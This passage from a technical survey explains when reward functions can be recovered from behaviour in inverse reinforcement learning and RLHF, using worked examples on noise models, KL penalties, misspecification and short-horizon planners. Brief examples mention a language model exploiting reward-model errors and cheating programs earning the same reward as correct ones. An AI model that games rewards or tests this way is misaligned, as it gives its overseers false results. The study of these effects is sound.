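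Any β above zero satisfies the rank condition. But if β is tiny, the agent has almost no reason to prefer one action to another, so it behaves almost the same whether the good state is rewarded or penalised. The negative of the true reward therefore fits the first expert perfectly and the second almost perfectly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour then consider a third environment, in which the agent can choose to stay in the good state. Behaviour that is optimal for the negated reward has a regret of about 4.81 there, while a reward of 1 at every step would add up to 10 with their discount factor of 0.9.

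The trouble is that the two invisible subspaces nearly overlap. Principal angles measure how nearly. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other, and each later angle is the smallest that remains among directions perpendicular to those already used. The first is always zero here, because both subspaces contain the constants. The second determines how well the observer can tell everything else apart. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal for the learned reward, then in any new environment its regret is at most

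ε = ε̂ / (c sin²(θ/2))

where θ is the second principal angle and c depends on the regularisation and the class of rewards. For small angles, halving θ makes the bound four times as large.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this in a grid where one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds increased the second angle and improved how well the learned reward transferred to a south wind and to a grid with rearranged controls. The bound is very loose because, with the usual entropy bonus, it contains a factor that grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ). It therefore explains the direction of the effect better than it predicts the size.

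They also show that a reward learned from one expert transfers to environments whose invisible subspace is close enough to the original environment's, measured by the largest principal angle between the two. This is consistent with the earlier result about arbitrarily small changes in the dynamics, because their theorem assumes that the rewards are bounded and that the agent's behaviour reveals their scale.

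### Choosing which environments to watch

Villin and colleagues let the learner choose which environment the next demonstration comes from. Their method estimates how strongly the expert's behaviour in each environment would respond to small changes in the reward. Changes with no effect on behaviour make up that environment's invisible subspace. The learner picks the environment that is expected to reveal the most about parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. Because these estimates are unreliable at first, the full method begins with a warm-up that cycles through the environments.

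In the main experiment, each environment had 20 states and 5 actions. The learner could choose among 10 training dynamics and received a total of 100 demonstrations. Villin and colleagues then tested the result on 1,000 unseen dynamics. The table shows the worst regret across these dynamics, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. In the "uniform" training sets, all pairs of dynamics differed about equally, while the "arbitrary" sets mixed similar and dissimilar ones.

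| Method | Uniform set | Arbitrary set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier environment-design method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL in one fixed environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Copying the expert's actions in one fixed environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
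| RIME, one policy imitating experts in several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

When all the training dynamics differed equally, having several mattered a great deal, but how the learner chose among them made little difference. In the arbitrary sets, choosing actively reduced the worst regret by about a third compared with taking turns. The active learner concentrated on dynamics from which rewards transferred well to the others, and on the one most unlike the rest.

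A reward inferred from demonstrations in a single environment transferred worse than a policy that simply copied the expert's actions, in both kinds of training set. Inferred rewards transferred better here only when the demonstrations came from several environments, although people often justify IRL by saying that rewards transfer better than policies.

The second experiment used 100 random mazes with 49 states and three goals of different value. Active choice without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case regret that taking turns reached with 100. It often picked unsolvable mazes, where walls blocked all three goals. An entropy-regularised expert wanders uniformly at random in these mazes, which shows that all the squares it can reach are equally rewarding. If one were more rewarding than the others, the expert would tend to go there. The same wandering by a perfect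 maximiser would be weaker evidence, since an indifferent maximiser may do anything, including heading straight for one square.

More demonstrations can't make up for a poor selection of environments. Villin and colleagues prove that, after the warm-up, the regret in any new environment is at most the sum of two terms. The first shrinks in inverse proportion to the total number of demonstrations, apart from logarithmic factors. The second is proportional to

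g⊥ B²

where B limits the size of the reward parameters and g⊥ measures how strongly behaviour in the new environment depends on parts of the reward that are invisible in all the training environments. This bias doesn't shrink with more demonstrations. It disappears if the training environments jointly reveal everything that matters in the new one, and otherwise only a different set of environments can reduce it.

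### What the observer must already know

These guarantees assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into behaviour. Villin and colleagues assume the observer also knows the strength of the randomness bonus. If the expert deviates from the assumed model, Villin and colleagues' bounds gain an error term proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal. Rolland and colleagues extend their results from entropy to similar penalties, but acknowledge that people do not follow this idealised model.

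The environments are also small enough to list every state, and the methods repeatedly compute optimal policies for them. Villin and colleagues assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They suggest a neural network could learn the features, but leave this to future work.

Another, less obvious assumption is that rewards have the form R(s, a). If rewards can also depend on the next state, each environment reveals only their average over next states, and two environments are far too few. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 rewards. Potential shaping accounts for 20 of these dimensions, which can be left undetermined because shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal. Each environment provides at most 20 × 4 = 80 independent numbers, so determining the other 1,980 dimensions takes at least 25 environments.

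### Acting well when ambiguity remains

Often no second environment is available, and the learner has to choose one of the reward functions that fit. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) does this by normalisation, which fixes the average reward in each state under some reference policy and so supplies exactly the |S| missing numbers. In its simulation of sepsis treatment, the reference policy is to give no treatment.

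In the delivery robot example, the reward function we recover depends on which action we use as the reference. If we require that "wait" always earns 0, only the original reward function fits. If we use "drive" instead, only the advantage fits, and it fails after the wiring fault. The robot's behaviour under sound wiring gives no reason to prefer either normalisation, so we need other knowledge to choose between them, such as that waiting carries no penalty.

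Hao and colleagues explicitly leave this ambiguity unresolved and study the statistical errors that arise after the choice. The obvious procedure estimates the reward in the old environment and then plans with it in the new one, so errors in the estimate carry over into the planning. Solving both problems jointly removes the largest effect of these errors. With 2,500 expert episodes, the joint method reduced the mean squared error in the estimated state values from 83.4 to 6.7, but the treatment policy's regret fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. The theory requires the expert's data to cover the situations that the best policy would encounter in the new environment.

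Another approach is to consider every reward function that fits the data. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing whatever minimises the worst-case loss across these functions. They call that minimal loss the uninformativeness of the data for the task at hand. It measures how much loss the differences between the remaining candidates could cause, whereas Skalse and colleagues ask whether those candidates are equivalent for some use.

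If A becomes unavailable in the three-action example and the only candidate reward functions are R1 = (2, 1, 0) and R2 = (2, 0, 1), a policy that picks B with probability p has an expected loss of 1 − p under R1 and p under R2. Always picking B or always picking C risks a loss of 1, while tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 0.5, the lowest worst case possible. The coin toss is optimal under the average of the two reward functions, (2, 0.5, 0.5), which isn't itself a candidate. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the most robust reward can similarly lie outside the set that fits the data. But an ordinary maximiser given (2, 0.5, 0.5) might still always pick B, because B and C tie.

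In the paper's example, a person values three kinds of objects along a road. The task is to estimate how much more she would like a policy of always steering right than one of always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the reward functions that still fit imply differences between −0.62 and 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An arbitrary choice among the reward functions that fit could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

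The guarantee is modest because the range includes zero, so the feedback doesn't even establish which policy she prefers. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm also handles only comparisons between two policies, and minimising the worst case ignores any reason to think one candidate more likely than another. The calculation does provide a way to tell when the data are insufficient. In the three-action example, observing a perfect maximiser choose once between B and C would reduce the uninformativeness from 0.5 to zero.

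## Agents that choose with noise or under an added penalty

In the three-action example, a perfect maximiser chooses A under R1 = (2, 1, 0), R2 = (2, 0, 1) and R3 = (20, 10, 0). An agent that makes mistakes can behave differently under each, even in the original environment.

### Two models of a noisy agent

A Boltzmann-rational agent takes better actions more often, with probabilities exponential in their value:

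π(a | s) = exp(β Adv⋆(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Adv⋆(s, a'))

The sum runs over all actions a' in state s, and β > 0 is the inverse temperature. When β is close to 0, the agent chooses almost uniformly at random, and as β grows, it approaches a perfect maximiser. Using Q⋆ in place of the advantage gives the same probabilities, because the two differ by V⋆(s), which cancels.

With β = 1, an agent with R1 gives A, B and C the weights e² ≈ 7.39, e ≈ 2.72 and 1. Dividing by their sum gives the first row of this table:

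| Reward function | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| R2 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 |
| R3 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.000000002 |

The three reward functions share an optimal policy, but the agents behave differently. Suppose R1 measures what the designer wants. By that measure, the agent with R1 earns 1.58 on average, the agent with R2 earns 1.42, and the agent with R3 earns almost exactly 2. The designer does best by using R3, whose rewards are ten times as large as R1's, because larger differences between rewards make mistakes rarer.

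A maximum causal entropy agent is the entropy-regularised agent from the previous section. Its bonus for randomness at each step is λH, where H = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s) is the entropy of the agent's choice. Entropy is 0 when the agent is certain to take one action and largest when all actions are equally likely. The policy that maximises reward and bonus together is

π(a | s) = exp(Q_λ(s, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q_λ(s, a')/λ)

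where the "soft" Q-function satisfies

Q_λ(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + γλ log Σ exp(Q_λ(s', a')/λ)]

The logarithm stands where the Bellman equation has a maximum over actions, and it approaches that maximum as λ shrinks.

The two models coincide for a single choice when λ = 1/β. They differ in longer tasks because a Boltzmann-rational agent values each action as if it would act perfectly afterwards, whereas a maximum causal entropy agent accounts for its own later randomness. Suppose an agent enters one of two rooms and then presses one of ten buttons, with γ = 0.9 and β = λ = 1. In the left room, one button gives 2 and the others give 0. In the right room, every button gives 1. Going left is optimal, and the Boltzmann-rational agent does so 71% of the time. The maximum causal entropy agent goes right 61% of the time, since the soft value of the left room is log(e² + 9) ≈ 2.80 and that of the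 right room is log(10e) ≈ 3.30. Going right is sensible for an agent this noisy, because in the left room it would press the good button only 45% of the time and earn 0.90 on average, compared with 1 in the right room.

### Why mistakes reveal the reward

As mentioned earlier, the behaviour of either agent determines the reward function up to shaping and redistribution. Skalse and colleagues prove this for an observer who knows β or λ. For the Boltzmann-rational policy, taking logarithms gives

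log π(a | s) − log π(a' | s) = β[Adv⋆(s, a) − Adv⋆(s, a')]

The most frequent action in each state has an advantage of 0, so these differences determine every advantage. The advantage is the reward after averaged shaping with V⋆ as the potential, so two reward functions with the same advantages can differ only by shaping and redistribution. The same argument works for the maximum causal entropy policy, with the soft value function as the potential.

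In the three-action example, the agent with R1 chooses A about 2.72 times as often as B, and B about 2.72 times as often as C. If β = 1, these ratios imply that A is worth 1 more than B, and B 1 more than C. The rewards (2, 1, 0) and (7, 6, 5) both fit, because shaping can add a constant to every reward here, but R2 and R3 don't.

A noisy agent's behavior reveals the full ordering of policies because the agent makes mistakes less often when they lose more reward. It therefore provides more information than a perfect agent's behavior, which reveals only the optimal policies.

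When an agent's errors don't depend on the values of the actions, its behavior tells an observer no more about the reward function than optimal behavior would. For example, an epsilon-greedy agent picks an action uniformly at random with probability ε and otherwise takes an optimal one. With ε = 0.3, it chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 under each of R1, R2 and R3, so an observer learns only that A is best.

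The theorem also assumes unlimited data. With β = 1, an agent with R3 chooses B about once in 22,000 times and C about once in 485 million, so few observers would ever find out how B compares with C. If β is tiny, the agent chooses almost uniformly, so an observer needs many observations to tell a slight preference from chance.

### Scale against temperature

Multiplying every reward by 10 and dividing β by 10 leaves the Boltzmann formula unchanged. An agent with R3 and β = 0.1 chooses A with probability 0.665, as does an agent with R1 and β = 1. Someone who doesn't know β therefore can't tell whether an agent has strong preferences and chooses with a lot of noise, or has weaker preferences and chooses with less. The inferred reward function still ranks all policies correctly, because multiplying rewards by a positive number doesn't change the order of the policies.

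This sensitivity to scale extends beyond the exponential formula. Skalse considers any continuous model of behaviour, in which small changes to the reward make only small changes to the policy. If multiplying a reward function by a positive constant never changes the policy, such a model must give the same policy for every reward function. This is because any reward function can be scaled down towards zero without changing the policy, so by continuity that policy equals the one for the zero reward.

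A perfect maximiser can ignore the scale of rewards because its behaviour is discontinuous. It switches from always choosing A to never choosing A when the reward for A drops from just above the next best reward to just below it. R1 and R3 are interchangeable for a perfect maximiser, but any agent that responds gradually to rewards must behave differently under some reward functions than under their multiples.

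### Adding a second term to the objective

Scale can matter to perfect maximisers too. Suppose choosing A now costs 3, whichever reward function the agent has:

| Reward function | A | B | C | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 with the cost | −1 | 1 | 0 | B |
| R2 with the cost | −1 | 0 | 1 | C |
| R3 with the cost | 17 | 10 | 0 | A |

R1 and R3 rank all policies the same way, but the penalty exceeds the advantage of A over B only under R1. Adding the penalty gives the three reward functions three different optimal policies, although they shared a single one before.

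More generally, suppose an agent maximises R plus an extra reward F, such as a penalty for energy use. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ have the same optimal policies for every choice of F exactly when their expected returns differ by the same constant for all policies. Adding F to both leaves this difference unchanged, so if it is constant, the optimal policies still match. If the difference varies between policies, setting F = −R₁ makes R₁ + F zero everywhere, so every policy is optimal for it, but some policies are not optimal for R₂ + F. Shaping and redistribution therefore preserve the optimal policies even when the agent faces an unknown added penalty, but scaling can change them.

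A limit works differently from a penalty. If an agent may choose A at most half the time, agents with R1 and R3 both split their choices evenly between A and B, because the limit removes some policies without changing the ranking of the rest. An agent with R2 splits its choices between A and C.

### The KL penalty in language models

The main practical case of an added term comes from training language models on human preferences. Developers first train a reward model to score responses as people would, and then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. If the score is the only objective, the language model may exploit the reward model's errors. Developers therefore typically subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains. The reference is often the language model as it was before this stage. For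 a prompt x and a response y, the objective is

E[r(x, y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and large if π often gives responses that are rare under the reference. Many papers write β for the weight λ, although it acts like a temperature rather than an inverse temperature.

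*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that one can fold the penalty into the reward, which becomes r(x, y) + λ log π_ref(y | x) − λ log π(y | x). This new reward depends on the policy itself, so the earlier results about fixed reward functions don't carry over to it. The optimum nevertheless has a simple form:

π⋆(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check the formula, one can use it to rewrite the objective as

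λ log Z(x) − λ KL(π ‖ π⋆)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero at π = π⋆ and positive for every other π. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) interprets the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/λ) as the evidence.

The KL penalty is closely related to the entropy bonus. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the identity

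−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(a) log π_ref(a)

If the reference is uniform, the last term is constant and the optimum is the Boltzmann-rational policy with β = 1/λ. The first table shows the resulting probabilities for the three reward functions with λ = 1. If the reference instead chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, still with λ = 1, the penalised optimum for R1 chooses C, the worst action under R1, most often (0.442, against 0.408 for A). For R2 it chooses C with probability 0.722, and for R3 it almost always chooses A.

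The optimal policy depends on the reward r and the penalty weight λ only through the ratio r/λ, so a penalty weight means little without the scale of the reward. Limiting the divergence from the reference policy, instead of penalising it, would remove this dependence on scale. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that each penalised optimum is also the best policy among those that diverge no more from the reference than it does. With a uniform reference and a limit of 0.266, the best policy under both R1 and R3 chooses A with probability 0.665.

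The reference also determines how the model breaks ties. The "pass the tests" reward gives 1 for a correct program, 1 for a cheat and 0 for a crash. If the reference produces these with probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, the penalised optimum writes correct programs twice as often as cheats for every λ > 0. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), as λ approaches zero the optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring responses that the reference supports. Here that limit is two thirds correct programs and one third cheats, whereas with no penalty every mixture of the two is optimal.

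A penalty can also make an agent ignore reward differences that matter to an unpenalised one. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) notes that KL-regularised training only reweights responses that already have nonzero probability under the reference model. Two reward functions that differ only in their score for a response with zero probability under that model therefore have the same optimal policy under the KL penalty, though their unpenalised optimal policies may differ.

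### What the penalty does in training

Without a penalty, a model that can earn the full reward with many different answers may give only one of them. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this tendency to the expected-return objective itself, and argues that the KL penalty counteracts the tendency without removing its cause and needs careful tuning. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the penalty preserves variety but lowers training accuracy, and that this trade-off is worthwhile if the original model is already capable.

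In principle, even a tiny penalty should preserve the reference's proportions among tied answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why this may fail in practice. A real network may be unable to represent the optimal policy exactly, which leaves only imperfect policies to select from. When λ is small, any advantage in the share of correct answers outweighs closeness to the reference, which can favour a policy that repeats a few safe answers. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction.

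In the mathematical training runs of *PrAg-PO* (2026), a larger penalty weight of 0.04 delayed the collapse of training but led to substantially lower accuracy. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the exact optimum at this weight multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e²⁵, or about 72 billion, so the optimum can't easily explain the loss of accuracy. *PrAg-PO* attributes the loss to the penalty restricting exploration during training.

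### Rewards that rank responses alike

Two reward models can put all responses in the same order and still produce different language models. Compare (2, 1, 0) with (2, 1.9, 0), using a uniform reference and λ = 1:

| Rewards for A, B and C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| (2, 1.9, 0) | 0.490 | 0.444 | 0.066 |

Both reward functions rank A above B and B above C, but under the second, B is nearly as good as A, so it is worth accepting only a small penalty to avoid B. They also rank policies differently. A policy that always chooses B gets as much reward as an even mixture of A and C under the first reward function, and nearly twice as much under the second. Both reward functions would score perfectly on a test that only checks whether a reward model picks the better of two responses.

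To find out which reward functions do share a penalised optimum, solve the closed form for the reward, as *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (2024) does:

r(x, y) = λ log(π⋆(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + λ log Z(x)

The last term is the same for all responses to a prompt. Someone who knows λ and both models can therefore recover the reward up to a constant for each prompt, at least for responses to which the reference model gives nonzero probability. Human comparisons don't determine this constant either. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) points out that one can then add any function of the prompt to the reward without changing how well it fits the comparisons.

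This ambiguity is harmless if developers use the reward unchanged, because the constant cancels in the optimum. But a non-linear transformation, such as one that gives diminishing returns for responses that are already good, makes the optimum depend on the constant. For example, applying the logarithm of the sigmoid function, log(1/(1 + e⁻ʳ)), to (2, 1, 0) gives a penalised optimum of 0.417, 0.346 and 0.237. Applying it to (7, 6, 5), which fits the same comparisons, gives 0.334, 0.334 and 0.332, so nearly all the preference for A disappears. The paper avoids this by first subtracting the reward of a chosen reference response to the same prompt, which removes the arbitrary constant.

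*InfAlign* (2024) makes the result depend only on how the reward ranks responses. Its calibration replaces each response's reward with a number between 0 and 1, in effect its percentile among the reference model's responses. Any strictly increasing transformation of the reward leaves these numbers unchanged, so (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1.9, 0) lead to the same penalised optimum. This is useful if the reward model's ranking is more reliable than the sizes of its reward differences, but it discards the information that B is almost as good as A under the second reward function.

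### Inferring rationality and reward together

An observer can learn about the reward from an agent's mistakes only if they know how the agent makes them. People are neither Boltzmann-rational nor maximisers of causal entropy, and their errors are often systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't determine both a person's reward function and how they choose.

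They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns reward functions into policies. Behaviour puts no restriction on the reward function, because for every reward function there is some planner that produces the observed policy. Someone who always chooses A may be

- a perfect maximiser of (2, 1, 0)
- a perfect minimiser of (−2, −1, 0)
- a creature of habit who chooses A whatever the rewards are

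If the agent may be a minimiser, the trade-off between scale and temperature extends to the sign of the reward. In the three-action example, β = −1 with rewards (−2, −1, 0) gives the same probabilities as β = 1 with (2, 1, 0). Observing the agent in more environments resolves much of the ambiguity for perfect maximisers, but it can't distinguish maximising R from minimising −R, because both produce the same behaviour in every environment. The potential harm is also large, since for any policy a helper follows, some reward function gives a regret at least half the worst possible.

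Preferring simple explanations does not identify the true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Reversing the signs of both takes only a few extra instructions, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the true one. The explanation by habit is close to the simplest possible, because it needs little beyond a description of the behaviour.

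They also argue that the explanation people would consider reasonable is more complicated than these. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much those people would pay for goods. A reasonable explanation would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the results on simplicity hold only for "reasonable" programming languages, a notion nobody has defined satisfactorily.

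The result doesn't rule out inferring what someone wants with the help of further assumptions. People often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions they didn't derive from observation alone. Even the assumption that someone chooses better options more often than worse ones excludes both the minimiser and the creature of habit.

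### When the noise model is wrong

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) determine how accurate such an assumption must be for the standard models. They consider an observer who assumes one model while the agent follows another, and who finds a reward function that fits the agent's behavior perfectly. The table shows which wrong assumptions are guaranteed to be harmless.

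| Assumed model | Actual behaviour that still yields the right optimal policies | Actual behaviour that still yields the right policy order |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any that takes every action sometimes and the optimal ones most often | Boltzmann-rational with another temperature |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | Maximum causal entropy with another weight |

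An observer who wrongly assumes that an agent is Boltzmann-rational can still infer the correct optimal policies. Suppose the observer assumes β = 1 and watches the epsilon-greedy agent that chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Since log(0.8/0.1) ≈ 2.08, the observer infers rewards of (2.08, 0, 0). If the true reward function is R1, the observer is right that A is best but wrong that B and C are equally good, which would matter if A became unavailable.

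The model fails when a bias makes a worse action the most frequent. If habit leads someone with R1 to choose B 60% of the time, the observer concludes that B is best, and more data strengthen that conclusion. In the two-room example, an observer who mistakes the maximum causal entropy agent for a Boltzmann-rational one would conclude that going right is optimal.

These results treat a learned reward function as either equivalent to the true one or not. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, instead measure the size of the error, using the distance that ranges from 0, for reward functions that order policies the same way, to 1. They prove that no continuous model of behaviour can guarantee a distance below 1 if the observed policy is even slightly inaccurate. For example, with β = 1, rewards of (0.02, 0.01, 0) give probabilities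 of 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330. The opposite rewards give the same probabilities in reverse order, so an error of less than one percentage point can reverse the inferred ranking.

Skalse remarks that reward functions so close to zero are unlikely in practice. But requiring large rewards doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the theorem also covers any set that contains all reward functions of some fixed size. The rewards (100.02, 100.01, 100) are large but lead to the same behaviour as (0.02, 0.01, 0). A useful requirement would have to apply to the differences in reward that remain after shaping and redistribution, so that it rules out agents that are nearly indifferent between their actions.

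The guarantees concern the worst case, and experimental results are more mixed. Skalse cites Chan and colleagues (2021), who tested many models from behavioural psychology and found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrink as the model improves. Learning the model of behaviour from data is harder. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases and rewards in separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties.

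## Agents with short horizons, other discounting or aversion to risk

Even an agent that makes no random errors can behave differently under two reward functions that rank all policies alike. The ranking is based on expected discounted return over the whole future, but some agents look only a few steps ahead, discount future rewards differently, or care about the uncertainty of a return as well as its average.

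### Planning a few steps ahead

Suppose an agent walks along a corridor towards a goal. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, all other steps give 0, and γ is 0.9. The agent compares all plans for the next three steps, takes the first step of the best one and then plans again. Ten steps from the goal, every three-step plan earns 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer either direction.

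If we now shape the reward with the optimal value function as the potential, the potential is 0.387 ten steps from the goal, 0.430 at nine steps and 0.349 at eleven. At distance 10, a step towards the goal earns 0.9 × 0.430 − 0.387 = 0, and a step away earns 0.9 × 0.349 − 0.387 ≈ −0.07. All along the corridor, steps towards the goal earn 0 and steps away earn a negative amount, so even an agent that looks only one step ahead walks straight to the goal.

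Shaping changes the return of an H-step plan by γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀), where s_H is the state in which the plan ends. The first term vanishes over an unlimited future, but for a short-sighted agent it remains and favours plans that end in states with high potential. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, point out that this is equivalent to the familiar technique of adding an estimated value for the last state a planner considers. Chess programs do this when they score the final position of each line of play. If the estimate is the optimal value function and the planner computes its averages exactly, the correction fully makes up for the short horizon.

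A badly chosen potential can do harm instead. The delivery robot from the first section earns 6 for driving to the shop, 3 for driving back and 0 for waiting, with γ = 0.5. If it looks only one step ahead, it always drives, which is optimal. If we give the shop a potential of 20, driving back earns 3 − 20 = −17 and waiting at the shop earns 0.5 × 20 − 20 = −10. A perfect planner still always drives, but the one-step robot drives to the shop and stays there, which lowers its return under the original reward from 10 to 6.

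A good potential can become a bad one when the dynamics change. Suppose a wall blocks the corridor ten steps from the goal, and the only detour starts further back. With the old potential, pushing against the wall earns 0.9 × 0.387 − 0.387 ≈ −0.04 and stepping back earns −0.07, so the one-step agent pushes forever. A perfect planner would take the detour if it led to the goal.

### One reward for the designer, another for the agent

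If a limited agent does badly with the designer's reward function, the designer can give it a different one. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, treat this as an optimisation problem in which the designer searches the available reward functions for the one that leads this particular agent to the highest return under the designer's own reward function. They conjecture that an agent without limitations gains nothing from the change.

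In their first experiment, an artificial bird looked for worms in a grid of three dead-end corridors. The designer's reward was 1 for eating a worm and 0 otherwise. Reaching a worm could require planning eight steps ahead, and the researchers varied the planning depth from 0 to 9. They added a bonus of 1 − 1/c for each action, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that state. The bonus encouraged the bird to search systematically when no worm was within its planning range.

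At depth 0 the bird moved at random under any reward, and from depth 8 the designer's reward was optimal. The bonus helped a great deal at the depths in between. At some depths, a bird with the best combination of rewards did at least as well as a bird that planned two steps further with the designer's reward.

Three other experiments used birds that could plan far ahead but had limited or inaccurate information about their surroundings. In one, the bird could see a worm only when standing on it. In another, it couldn't tell two dark cells apart. In the last, its model omitted the effect of the worm's location on the direction of a strong wind. In the last two experiments, the added terms penalised visits to places where the bird's predictions were often wrong and rewarded actions it had rarely tried. The table shows the average number of worms eaten per step.

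| Limitation | Random movement | Designer's reward | Best reward found | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot see distant worms | 0.0060 | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Cannot tell dark cells apart | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Misunderstands the wind | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

The reference agents either lacked the limitation or, in the dark room, avoided the dark cells altogether. With the designer's reward, the bird that couldn't see distant worms ate far less than one that moved at random. The best reward found for it weighted the bonus for neglected actions at 0.989 and eating at 0.147. An agent that maximised that reward perfectly might well eat fewer worms in order to vary its actions. The shaped reward that left the delivery robot stranded ranked all policies correctly, whereas the bird's reward helped it without that guarantee. Sharing optimal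 policies with the designer's reward is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a good result with a limited agent.

These gains show what is possible but may not be typical, because the researchers built the four bird environments to expose particular limitations. They also found the rewards by simulating the agent with many candidates, which requires a way to measure success by the designer's standard. The fifth experiment used an existing task, in which a learner swings a two-jointed arm above a line. Rewarding the height of the arm's tip helped at every resolution of the learner's value estimates except the coarsest. The researchers also found some evidence that rewards transfer between environments. With the reward tuned for the dark room, the agent earned 0.0782 in the windy environment, more than twice what it earned with the designer's reward. *Reward Design via Online Gradient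 Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) replaces the search with a method that adjusts the reward while the agent is acting.

Potential shaping can't correct every limitation of an agent. Suppose two plans start in the same state and end in the same state after the same number of steps, but pass through different states on the way. Shaping changes both returns by the same amount, whatever the potential, so it can't favour one route over the other as a general reward function can. Sorg and colleagues (2011) show that this matters for planners that estimate averages from random samples, because sampling errors arise throughout a plan, not only at its end. For such planners, an optimised reward can outperform even the best estimate of the final states' values.

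### Changing the discount factor

Looking only one step ahead is the same as planning with γ = 0. Intermediate discount factors raise the same problem. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 0.6 now and end the episode, or wait one step and receive 1. The designer shapes the reward for γ = 0.9 and gives the waiting state a potential of 1. Waiting then earns 0.9 immediately, and the later reward becomes 1 − 1 = 0.

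| Reward function | Discount factor | Value of taking 0.6 | Value of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Wait |
| Shaped for 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Wait |
| Plain | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Take 0.6 |
| Shaped for 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Wait |

At γ = 0.9 the two reward functions are equivalent, but at γ = 0.5 they lead to different choices. In general, if the designer builds the shaping for γ₁ and the agent discounts by γ₂, the shaping term splits into

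γ₁Φ(s') − Φ(s) = (γ₂Φ(s') − Φ(s)) + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s')

The bracketed part is correct shaping for the agent, so it doesn't change which policies are optimal. The last term is an extra reward for entering states with high potential, here 0.4 for waiting. It disappears only when the discount factors match or the potential is zero. If the potential is the same everywhere, the extra reward is the same at every step, which is harmless as long as episodes never end.

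Designers can make this mistake without changing the agent's discount factor, by leaving it out of the shaping bonus. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes rewards written by a language model that omit the discount correction, so they are not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. For example, a bonus of Φ(s') − Φ(s) is shaping for γ₁ = 1, so an agent with γ₂ = 0.9 receives an extra 0.1Φ(s') at every step.

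Whether it is bad for the agent to keep waiting depends on why its discount factor is 0.5. If the designer's own discount factor is 0.9 and the agent's is lower only to make learning easier, the shaped reward corrects the agent's impatience. If 0.5 reflects how much delay matters, the agent loses 0.1 by following the shaped reward. Someone who infers a reward from patient people and uses it to plan for impatient ones faces this second problem.

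An observer who saw the agent at both discount factors could tell the two reward functions apart, as in the earlier section on watching several environments. Cao and colleagues extend their result to tasks with continuous states, linear effects of actions and quadratic rewards, provided a simple condition holds.

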